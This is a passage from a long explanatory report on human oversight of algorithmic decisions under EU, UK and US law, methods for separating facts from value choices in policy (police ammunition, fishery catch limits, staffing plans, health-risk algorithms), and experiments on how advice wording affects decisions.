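In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that companies must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied, according to Rijo. The case began when an Austrian woman could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. A company that invokes a trade secret must put the claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer. The judges added that providing only a formula is not enough, and that it could help to tell people how different personal data would have changed the result.

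German courts then disagreed about how much a person must prove. In January 2026 the Bavarian appeal court OLG Bamberg said in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* that creating or passing on a score was not enough. The automated decision had to take effect directly, without a third party stepping in on its own responsibility. On that reading, almost any bank clerk's involvement would take the score outside Article 22.

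On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier for people to prove that a SCHUFA score had harmed them. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that four people had demanded to know how SCHUFA calculated their scores. The court overturned their victories in a lower court because nobody had established that the scores had harmed them. But Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* explains that someone who shows that SCHUFA sent a score to a company, and that the company turned them down soon afterwards, now benefits from a presumption that the score was decisive.

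This is a sensible way to allocate the burden, because the applicant cannot see how the bank decides. But people have to be refused before they can ask for the explanation. Beata Hubrig makes this complaint in the title of a 2026 commentary, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts").

A German law that took effect on 20 November 2026 largely removes that condition. According to Reuters, SCHUFA must now explain its calculations even if no one has lost a loan or a flat. The law also creates a national exception to Article 22 for scoring, according to the text in a Bundestag paper. It covers both creating and using a score. The old law regulated only use, a defect the Wiesbaden judges had noticed.

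The SCHUFA test can also apply inside a single organisation. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH) used it in a case about an employment service whose own advisers saw a computer's estimate of each jobseeker's chances. As restated by the VwGH (2026), the test is whether the profiling "decisively guides" what the other party does.

Regulators have an easier task when no human takes part in the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, cites a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes part of this. It says its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*.

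### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help decide who receives public benefits. A provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

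Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for placing the duty concerning automation bias on providers, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people work. A provider can display a warning but cannot reduce a deployer's caseload. Making people aware of the bias is also a modest goal, since even payment and feedback did not eliminate cognitive surrender.

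No one has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published that July postponed it. The new date for stand-alone systems in areas such as credit, employment and education is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

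The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Since 5 February 2026, organisations may make significant decisions this way, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

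The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, set out its reading of the test in March 2026 in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, a reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant information, and have the authority and discretion to change the result. The review has to come before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the unchecked decisions.

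Designing the system does not count either. A manager who sets the cut-off score makes an important choice about every future applicant without considering any of them individually. The ICO makes an exception for simple rules. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others, the shop has made the decision. A lettings platform that uses people's payment history and behaviour to judge whether they may rent is different, because the system evaluates the person.

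The regulator found that the test is hard to apply in recruitment. Most employers it spoke to thought their tools only supported decisions, because a manager selected the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who studies applicants marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. Those rejections are solely automated, even though the manager properly considers the successful candidates.

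This guidance may change. The consultation closed in May 2026, and Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) described a statutory code on the subject as still forthcoming in November. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, courts will have to take that code into account, but it is not expected to take effect until 2027.

### Reserving denials for clinicians

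American health insurance rules focus on who may deny care. Medicare Advantage insurers must have a physician or another suitably qualified health professional review a case before they deny care as medically unnecessary. Rules that took effect in 2024 also require them to consider the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare explained how this applies to algorithms. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but it cannot end the care based on that prediction alone and must first reassess the patient. The guidance describes almost exactly the use of predictions that patients allege in the nH Predict lawsuits.

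California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's circumstances. The software also may not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients.

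Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This covers a nurse's recommendation as well as an algorithm's, so an insurer cannot avoid the rule by having another employee pass on the algorithm's output.

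Even when a clinician signs a decision, the review behind it may be minimal. In 2023 the journalists Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna said that the process was a simple check on claims for care patients had already received. The newer laws specify what a clinician must consider but set no minimum review time.

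The state laws also leave out many patients, because federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage or applying their insurance rules to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

### Two hundred files a day

Suppose a council official handles 200 benefit claims a day. Software scores each one and marks 180 for approval and 20 for refusal. The official has an average of 2.4 minutes per claim in an eight-hour day, and glances at each one and confirms every result.

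| Rule | What matters | Result for this official |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | How strongly the outcome depends on the score | The refusals are automated decisions, and unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK test | Meaningful involvement in each decision | All 200 are automated, and the council owes the claimants safeguards |
| AI Act, once it applies | The system's design and the overseer's competence, authority and support | The provider or the council may have breached its duties, whoever made the decisions |
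| US health insurance rules, if these were claims for care | Who denied the claim and what they considered | An official who is not a clinician could approve claims but not deny any as medically unnecessary |

How the official divides the time matters as well as the number of files. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 180 proposed approvals would take 90 minutes and leave 19.5 minutes for each proposed refusal. If the official were a qualified clinician, this would meet much of what the American rules require. Under the ICO's draft, however, the 180 approvals would probably still count as automated, because granting a benefit also has legal effects. This can matter to a claimant who is approved for less than they should receive.

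Article 22 is harder to apply to the careful official. If 19 of the 20 refusals stand after a full review, the outcome still matches the score in almost all cases, as it did in the SCHUFA case. The council's best evidence would be written reasons that are based on the claimant's file and would make sense to someone who had never seen the score.

### Green's objection

These rules assume that a person in the right position can oversee an algorithm. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Staff struggle to tell good outputs from bad ones, and neither training nor explanations reliably solve the problem.

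Green also argues that the policies do harm because the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or contentious tools, and shifts responsibility from the people who chose the tool to the official who uses it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

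The argument that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is hard to test, because nobody knows which tools agencies would have abandoned without the rules. The ICO's findings give it some support. Employers cited the manager at the end of the process as proof that they were not automating decisions, when in practice they often were.

The law has arguably improved since Green wrote, because under SCHUFA and the UK draft a decision can count as automated even if a person nominally reviews it. But this addresses only reviewers who don't try, and Green's main concern is that conscientious ones fail too.

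Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Someone may also be there to answer for the result, to slow the process down or to treat the claimant with dignity. A benefits officer who never finds a mistake can still listen to the person whose claim is about to fail. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to specify which role the person should fill, since each requires different working conditions. These other roles don't correct a wrong score, however, so the argument supports involving a person more than it supports using the tool.

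Laux (2023) accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes overseeing them too, for example through collective decisions and outside scrutiny. This is fairly close to Green's position. They differ more over whether an agency should have to prove in advance that its oversight works.

Part of Green's objection applies especially to all-or-nothing tests. A British employer does not have to give rejected candidates any of the special safeguards if its managers do just enough to make their involvement meaningful, so the law rewards it for doing that much and no more. Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this by giving people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly harms them, even if a person made the decision. A council in the EU would have to give that explanation to a claimant it turned down even if its official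 had read all 200 files closely.

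## Methods for separating facts from choices

To show that a refusal involved more than confirming a score, a council official has to know which parts of the calculation came from evidence and which came from someone's preferences. Several fields have procedures for separating the two, and one of the earliest came from a dispute about bullets.

### Police ammunition in Denver

In 1974 the Denver police department wanted to replace its standard bullets with hollow-points, which expand on impact. Officers complained that the standard bullets did not reliably stop an armed attacker. Civil liberties and community groups objected that hollow-points caused terrible injuries. Because each side argued for or against a particular bullet, politicians ended up judging ballistics while ballistics experts recommended policy.

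The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman described in 1976 how they divided the problem. Officials and citizens considered three aims: stopping an attacker, limiting the injury and protecting bystanders. They rated made-up bullets described only by how well they met each aim, and the researchers worked out from the ratings how much weight each person gave to each aim. Ballistics experts separately rated real bullets on the same three aims, without recommending one. A formula then combined the two sets of judgments:

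score = w₁ × stopping power + w₂ × low injury + w₃ × safety of bystanders

The weights (w₁, w₂ and w₃) add up to 1 and come from the officials and citizens. The ratings come from the experts.

Different groups weighted the three aims differently, and the city settled on equal weights. The bullet with the best score was not the one the police had asked for. Experts rated it better than the old bullet at stopping attackers and less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. The city council adopted it and the other parties accepted it. Since the new bullet beat the old one on all three aims, any set of weights would have favoured the change, and the weights affected only the choice among possible replacements.

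In an invented example, the police and a civil rights group both put 30 percent of the weight on bystander safety. The police put 60 percent on stopping power and 10 percent on low injury, while the civil rights group puts 20 percent on stopping power and 50 percent on low injury.

| Bullet | Stopping power | Low injury | Safety of bystanders | Score, police weights | Score, rights group's weights | Score, equal weights |
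|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 50 | 66 | 46 | 53 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 80 | 60 | 44 | 64 | 57 |

The police prefer A and the rights group prefers C, but both rank B second. They can see this without changing their minds about ballistics or policing.

The method can go wrong when people set weights without knowing how far apart the options are. In the table, the ratings for bystander safety run only from 50 to 60. Suppose the experts stretched every scale so that the worst of the three bullets scored 0 and the best scored 100. With the same police weights, A would then score 60 and B would score 72, so the police would appear to prefer B although neither the bullets nor the police's values had changed. The people choosing the weights should compare actual differences, such as how much stopping power they would give up to move from the least safe bullet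 to the safest, instead of deciding how important "safety" is in general.

Adding up scores also assumes that more of one thing can make up for less of another. Someone who thinks that no gain in stopping power justifies any extra danger to bystanders cannot express that view as a weight. An aim that nobody listed, such as public trust in the police, gets a weight of zero.

The equal weights in Denver's formula were a political compromise, and the formula could not justify them. But an explicit compromise is easier to challenge than one hidden in a preference for a bullet. *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, a later article on separating "truth from justice", argues more generally that without explicit methods of this kind, people waste knowledge they already have and get into unnecessary disputes.

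### The chance of overfishing

American fisheries managers routinely use a similar division of labour. Eight regional councils recommend catch limits for federal waters, each with advice from a committee of scientists. On the Pacific coast, the scientists estimate the overfishing limit, the catch that would result from fishing a stock at the highest sustainable rate. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Annual catch limits and other management thresholds* calls this estimate a scientific determination "as opposed to policy".

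The scientists also estimate how uncertain the limit is, a figure known as σ (sigma). The council then chooses P*, the acceptable probability that the permitted catch will turn out to exceed the true limit. These figures combine as

catch = limit × exp(zσ)

where z is the point on the standard normal curve that has a proportion P* of the curve below it. The formula assumes that the true limit is equally likely to be above or below the estimate, and that its logarithm follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a P* of 0.40, z is −0.253. If σ is 0.36, zσ is −0.091 and exp(−0.091) is 0.913, so an estimated limit of 1,000 tonnes allows a catch of 913 tonnes. Choosing a P* of 0.50 would make z zero, and the permitted catch would equal the estimated limit however uncertain that estimate was.

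The σ of 0.36 comes from *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011), which compared successive assessments of 17 Pacific fish stocks to see how much the estimates of each stock's size varied. For Pacific whiting, 15 assessments put the 1985 spawning stock anywhere between 1.2 and 5.9 million tonnes. Stocks with poorer data get a larger σ, as high as 2.0.

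| P* (chosen by the council) | z | Catch as a share of the limit, σ = 0.36 | Catch as a share of the limit, σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.126 | 96% | 78% |
| 0.40 | −0.253 | 91% | 60% |
| 0.25 | −0.674 | 78% | 26% |

A catch of 78 percent of the limit appears twice in the table. It could come from a cautious council with good data or a bold council with poor data, and an outsider who saw only the percentage could not tell which.

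The Pacific sardine is a real example of the second kind. For the 2026–27 season, the scientists kept the previous year's limit of 4,645 tonnes and, because they had no new assessment, used a σ of 2.0. With a P* of 0.45, the formula gives 3,613 tonnes, the figure the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2026) reported in April. The council then set the actual catch limit at 2,200 tonnes, under a plan to rebuild the stock.

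Estimating σ also requires judgment. Ralston and colleagues tried three ways of measuring the variation between assessments, which gave averages of 0.31, 0.34 and 0.38. The scientific committee chose the middle method, partly because its results were unlikely to change much with each new assessment. At a P* of 0.40, using the highest value instead of the lowest would have changed the catch by less than two percentage points, while the council's choice between a P* of 0.40 and one of 0.25 changes it by 13 points.

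A more serious weakness is that the σ of 0.36 leaves out errors in forecasting the stock and in estimating the sustainable rate of fishing, so Ralston and colleagues treat it as a lower bound. If the true σ were twice as large, a council that chose a P* of 0.40 would be accepting a 45 percent chance of exceeding the limit. P* also covers only the chance of overfishing, and a council might reasonably care how far the catch could exceed the limit.

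### How the council uses its discretion

The Pacific council still caps P* at 0.45, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026). But the scientists have revised σ, and since 2021 they have also increased it as an assessment ages. For canary rockfish in 2027, they put the limit at 694 tonnes, and a P* of 0.45 reduced this to 643 tonnes, or 93 percent, which implies a σ of about 0.61. The default rules would have cut the catch further, to 606 tonnes, but the council chose to allow the full 643. It could not have allowed more because, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service, its catch limits may not exceed the level its scientists recommend.

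Other regions choose different values. The North Pacific council allows a P* of up to 0.49, while several others choose 0.40 or lower, according to *Harvest Specifications Flexibilities and Adaptive Management in the Groundfish Fishery* (2025), a joint staff report from the National Marine Fisheries Service and the Pacific Fishery Management Council. For stocks with little data, the Gulf Council (2011) approved a rule that did not use P* and let the council pick 100, 85, 75 or 65 percent of the limit. That rule is simpler, but a council that picks 75 percent does not learn what chance of overfishing it has accepted.

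The joint report also considers raising the Pacific cap to 0.499. This would almost eliminate the safety margin, since the permitted catch would be 99.5 percent of the limit even for a stock with a σ of 2.0. The staff noted that the scientists would first have to confirm that a higher cap did not require them to change σ. If they raised σ because the council had accepted more risk, they would be using their estimate of uncertainty to influence policy. The papers for the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *September 2026 Council Meeting* (2026) show that an analysis of more flexible catch rules was still in draft.

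A dispute over widow rockfish was a harder test of the division. The catch limit for 2025 was 11,237 tonnes, and under the default rules it would have dropped by 59 percent, to 4,596 tonnes, in 2027. In November 2025 the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025) asked for projections of a gentler reduction that departed from the usual rule but kept the stock above 40 percent of its unfished size in 2029. The scientists later recommended an overfishing limit of 6,239 tonnes, which they had calculated from the yield of a stock at that 40 percent level. Under the default rules, the overfishing limit for 2027 would have been 4,916 tonnes.

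In April 2026 the council kept an option of 6,720 tonnes, above the scientists' new limit, and told staff to consult government lawyers, after which it might ask the scientists to reconsider. In June the scientists stood by 6,239 tonnes, and the council adopted a catch of 6,238 (Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2026). The council's *Groundfish Harvest Specifications and Management Measures for 2027-28 (Including Amendment 38)* lists the rule as "OFL – 1", where OFL stands for overfishing limit. A margin of one tonne corresponds to a P* of almost exactly 0.5. The council relied on federal guidance that lets it phase in a large cut, and the scientists called the approach justifiable for this case only.

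The scientists' limit held, and the council didn't get its 6,720 tonnes. But the limit had risen by 27 percent after the council asked for a gentler cut, because the scientists had used a different definition of sustainable yield. Both definitions may be defensible, but choosing between them was less purely scientific than the council's own description of an overfishing limit suggests.

New evidence and economic hardship can both be good reasons to allow more fishing, but only new evidence is a reason to change the estimate of how many fish there are. In an emergency rule for 2026, the National Marine Fisheries Service raised the catch limits for canary rockfish and two other species, citing new projections that showed more fish than earlier assessments had and significant economic loss caused by the existing limits. A reader can dispute either reason without disputing the other.

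### Givens, choices for now and choices for later

Denver's method and the fisheries formula both assume that people know which decision they are making. Decision analysts, who help organisations work through complicated choices, use a three-level *decision hierarchy* to identify that decision. The top level contains the givens, which are decisions already made that the group will not reopen, the middle level contains the choices to make now, and the bottom level contains choices that can wait.

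A project team lists every open question and proposes a level for each, and whoever holds the decision right confirms the list. The team then combines the middle-level choices into complete alternatives, and the forecasters estimate how each alternative would turn out.

For example, suppose a city has decided to build one new ambulance station for no more than $6 million, and treats the station and the budget as givens. It must choose among three sites and two building sizes, which makes six alternatives. The choice among four possible shift patterns can wait until the station is nearly finished. If the analysts included it now, they would have 24 alternatives to model, and the council would spend meeting time comparing shift patterns.

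The hierarchy fails if a given is only a habit or a modelling assumption. If the limit of one station came from a consultant's software that could handle only one, nobody with the right to decide ever ruled out two. A simple safeguard is to record who decided each given and when. A choice left for a later stage may also be gone by then, because earlier decisions can settle it. For example, a small building on a tight site settles whether the station can ever take a third ambulance.

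The levels also depend on who is deciding. The budget is a given for the ambulance service but a choice for the city council. A manager who calls it fixed is right that the service can't change it, but anyone who wants a larger budget can make the case to the council.

### Estimates, targets and commitments

In a 2006 book on software projects, the engineer Steve McConnell separated three things that people often call an estimate. An *estimate* is a prediction of how long the work will take or what it will cost. A *target* is what the organisation wants. A *commitment* is a promise to deliver something specific by a certain date.

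The people who will do the work supply the estimate, preferably as a range of dates with a probability for each, and the sponsor supplies the target. If the estimate and target are far apart, the sponsor and the team change the scope, the staffing or the date before someone with the authority to commit does so.

Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records to a new system within 16 weeks, when the licence for the old one expires. The team estimates a 10 percent chance of finishing by then, 50 percent within 20 weeks and 80 percent within 24. Leaving the oldest records in an archive would save about four weeks, so the hospital could commit to 20 weeks with an 80 percent chance of success and pay to extend the old licence for a month. The programmers should not be the ones to decide whether 80 percent is safe enough or whether doctors can do without the oldest records for a while.

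Often, a manager who hears "20 weeks" replies that this is too long and asks the team to estimate again. The team comes back with 16. Nobody has learned anything new about the work, so the second figure is the target presented as an estimate, and the hospital has lost its only real estimate.

Targets and commitments can still distort an estimate even when the terms are kept separate. A team that hears the target first may anchor its estimate on it. Staff who expect punishment for late delivery will add a margin to their estimates, and a team given 24 weeks may use all of them even if 20 would have been enough. Records of past projects therefore show how long people took under the commitments they had, which can differ from how long the work required.

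Treating an estimate as a target can also affect patients. NaviHealth did this to nH Predict's estimate with its 1 percent rule for nursing-home stays, although the patients' medical needs had not changed.

### Testing a staffing plan

These methods suggest five questions to ask about any figure in a plan:

- Would the figure change if new evidence came in and everyone's priorities stayed the same?
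- Would it change if someone's priorities changed and the evidence stayed the same?
- Who could lawfully change it?
- Does anyone have to settle it now?
- Does it describe what the organisation expects, what it wants or what it has promised?

A hypothetical plan for a council's home-care service for elderly people ends with the conclusion that the service "requires" 34 carers this winter.

| Line in the plan | Figure | What would change it | Who could lawfully change it | What it is |
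|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in a typical week | 900 | Evidence | Nobody by choice, though the analyst can correct it | Estimate |
| Visits to staff for | 1,000, with a one-in-ten chance of needing more | Evidence or priorities | The council's care committee | Choice based on a forecast |
| Time with each client | 45 minutes (past average: 35) | Priorities | The care committee | Target |
| Travel per visit | 15 minutes | Evidence | Nobody by choice, though the analyst can correct it | Estimate |
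| Paid hours per carer | 37.5 a week | Negotiation | The council and the union, by agreement | Commitment |
| Hours lost to leave, sickness and training | 20% | Evidence or priorities | Depends on the part | Mixture |
| Carers needed | 34 | Any line above | Nobody directly | Result |

A thousand visits of an hour each, including travel, take 1,000 hours. Each carer is available for 80 percent of 37.5 hours, or 30 hours, so the service needs 33.3 carers, which rounds up to 34.

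The answer depends heavily on two of the lines. If the committee kept visits at the past average of 35 minutes and staffed for a typical week, the service would need 750 hours and 25 carers. Longer visits alone account for six of the 34 posts, and cover for busy weeks alone for four. The forecast of demand is the same in every version.

The 20 percent needs to be split into sickness, annual leave and training before anyone can question it. Sickness is an estimate, while annual leave is a commitment with a legal minimum that neither the council nor the union can bargain away. Training is the manager's choice, and because it is included in the same line as sickness, a manager could cut it without anyone else noticing.

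The question about timing applies to the last line. If recruiting a carer takes three months, the council must decide on permanent posts now, but it can wait until January to decide whether to hire agency staff for the busiest weeks, so it may not need all 34 as permanent employees.

Suppose the finance director can pay for only 30 carers, who can provide 900 hours a week. The service could provide 900 visits of 45 minutes or 1,000 visits of about 39 minutes, and the committee can lawfully choose either. The committee cannot choose how long travel takes, but if the plan gives only the total number of carers, someone could make 30 appear to be enough by lowering the assumed travel time to 9 minutes.

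These questions won't separate fact from choice in every case. Travel time, for instance, depends partly on how the service arranges its rounds, and sending the same carer to a client every day may lengthen journeys. The 15-minute estimate therefore assumes a choice about rounds. The right response is to write that choice down as another line, and to stop splitting lines when doing so would barely change the number of carers.

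### The argument from inductive risk

The main objection to all these methods is that the factual side already contains value judgments, even when nobody has slipped a preference into the wrong line. Richard Rudner, a philosopher of science, gave the classic version in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). The argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
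2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. So scientists, in their work as scientists, make value judgments.

Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. People rightly demand more evidence for the first. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a factual claim *inductive risk*, and much of regulation depends on how that risk is handled. In *Science and Values in the Regulatory Process*, Ashford (1988) treats the central question as how much evidence should require a regulator to act.

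The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 by denying the first premise. He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to act on it. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single level of evidence could be enough for all of them. For example, a forecaster who announced "there will be a flood" to the two towns with flood thresholds of 20 and 50 percent would have to pick a threshold that was wrong for at least one of them. A forecast of 30 percent lets each town apply its own threshold.

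Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p is accepting a second hypothesis, that the probability is p. The scientist must decide that the evidence for the second hypothesis is strong enough, which still requires a value judgment.

A forecaster can give 30 percent as a best judgment without first accepting that 30 percent is correct. But the forecaster still has to decide which data to trust, which model to use and when to stop checking. Errors in those decisions also have consequences, and the final probability may not reflect them.

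Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, develops this stronger form of the argument using research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. In a study published in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses for two years and compared them with a control group. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Officials in Maine used a re-examination sponsored by industry to weaken the state's water-quality standards.

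In a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a pathologist who calls harmless tissue a tumour makes dioxin look more dangerous and may prompt unnecessary regulation, while one who calls a tumour harmless may leave people exposed. Suppose that 10 of 50 rats have clear tumours and another 10 are borderline. The study will report a cancer rate of 20 or 40 percent depending on which mistake the pathologist is more anxious to avoid, and the regulator will receive that rate as raw data.

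Douglas gives two reasons why it is not enough to report the borderline slides as borderline and carry the uncertainty through to the final result. First, the uncertainty can be hard to measure. For example, some studies rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows well how unreliable they are. Second, as in Rudner's regress, someone must still judge whether the estimate of uncertainty is good enough.

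Regulators could instead make the value judgments. An agency might publish an instruction telling pathologists in advance to count every borderline slide as a tumour. That works for choices people can foresee. But Douglas points out that outsiders would have to follow the research at every stage to catch the unforeseen ones, and that often only the scientists know where an error could occur. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists on the project realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and one of them, Hans Bethe, worked out that the chance was negligible.

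Douglas holds that values may help decide how much evidence a claim needs but may not replace that evidence. For example, a pathologist may be cautious about doubtful slides but may not ignore a clear tumour.

### Choosing what a model predicts

In predictive software, the most important value judgment may come before anyone collects data or judges a doubtful case. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The programme was meant for the people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted what each patient's care would cost the following year.

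Cost can stand in for need because sick people generally use more care and insurers keep good records of it, but it understated Black patients' needs relative to white patients'. American hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The difference was about $1,800 a year for people with the same number of chronic illnesses. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Among patients with scores high enough to qualify automatically, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

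Checking how accurately the model predicted costs would have found nothing wrong, because the harm came from the choice of what to predict. The researchers trained new models on the same data to see how much this choice mattered. When the model predicted total cost, 14 percent of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, the share was 27 percent. They also worked with the manufacturer on a version that combined health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent.

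Counting illnesses also has drawbacks. It treats a mild condition like a severe one unless someone adds weights, and it misses undiagnosed illnesses. A hospital trying to save money might have a legitimate reason to predict cost, provided that it told patients and staff that this was the programme's purpose. Data could not show which of these aims the programme should have, but the test question about priorities would have exposed the choice, because changing the aim from saving money to treating illness would have changed the scores while the patients and their records stayed the same.

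### What separation can still achieve

Rudner and Douglas are right that no procedure can produce facts untouched by values, but some value judgments in a calculation matter more than others. People can often measure how much one matters by changing it and running the calculation again. Different ways of estimating σ moved the permitted catch by less than two percentage points, so a council can safely leave that choice to its scientists. Changing what the health algorithm predicted nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, so the people accountable for the programme should make that choice.

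In this test, analysts can rerun only the alternatives they have thought of. In the health case, the data already included the diagnoses needed to build a different model, but somebody first had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

Separating facts from choices also helps people find out what they disagree about. Two regulators who want different dioxin standards may disagree about the borderline slides, how harm rises with dose, or how much a stricter standard should be allowed to cost. More rat studies might resolve the dispute over dose but not the one over cost. Douglas argues that scientists who state their values openly make such disagreements easier to locate, even when nobody can resolve them. The case against value-free science therefore supports much of what Hammond and Adelman were trying to do in Denver. It means that the experts' ratings were open to challenge,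 but the city still had good reason not to let the experts choose its bullet.

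## How outputs are worded and when they are shown

An organisation's policy can separate facts from choices while its software still combines them in what it displays. A program that estimates a caller's risk of becoming violent might display "risk of violence" or "call the police". The second message includes a judgment about how much risk justifies calling the police. Designers also choose how to express the risk, whether to give reasons, and when to show the output. Experiments on these choices suggest that most ways of protecting people from bad advice also make good advice less useful.

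### "Call the police" or "risk of violence"

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of message in an experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, they had to send medical help or, if they thought the man might turn violent, call the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

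Some participants received no advice. The others saw the output of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers had trained one version to suggest police help much more often for African-American and Muslim men, using only 2,000 short example sentences. Another version treated the groups equally. Some of the participants who saw the model's output received it as a recommendation, such as a message that the model "thinks you should call for police help". Others saw the same output as a flag for risk of violence.

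Without advice, participants treated the groups alike. When clinicians saw the biased model's recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Neither difference appeared when the biased model gave flags instead of recommendations.

The researchers also measured how much a signal favouring police help raised the odds that a participant would call the police. An odds ratio of 1 means the signal had no effect.

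| Participants and model | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |

For a clinician who would otherwise call the police in 25 percent of cases, an odds ratio of 2.82 raises that to 48 percent, while an odds ratio of 0.87 lowers it to about 22 percent. The decrease is too small to distinguish from chance.

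Flags also reduced the influence of the unbiased model. For the same clinician, its recommendation would raise the figure to 48 percent, but its flag would raise it to only 34 percent. Non-experts showed no clear response to its flags. The experiment could not measure any resulting loss of accuracy because it had no record of which callers really were dangerous. It measured only whether people followed the model and treated the groups equally.

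The two displays differed in how often they showed a message, as well as in wording. When the model favoured medical help, participants in the recommendation groups saw that advice, while those in the flag groups saw no flag. The flags' weaker influence may therefore come partly from participants seeing fewer messages. Someone also has to choose the level of risk at which a flag appears.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, an earlier flight-simulator experiment, supports the same view. It compared three groups of nine pilots: one had a display describing the icing on their aircraft, one had a display telling them what to do about it, and one had neither. Both displays helped when their information was correct, but wrong information left pilots worse off than having no display. The harm was greatest with commands and in unfamiliar icing conditions.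 The researchers concluded that descriptions may be preferable to commands unless a system is perfectly reliable.

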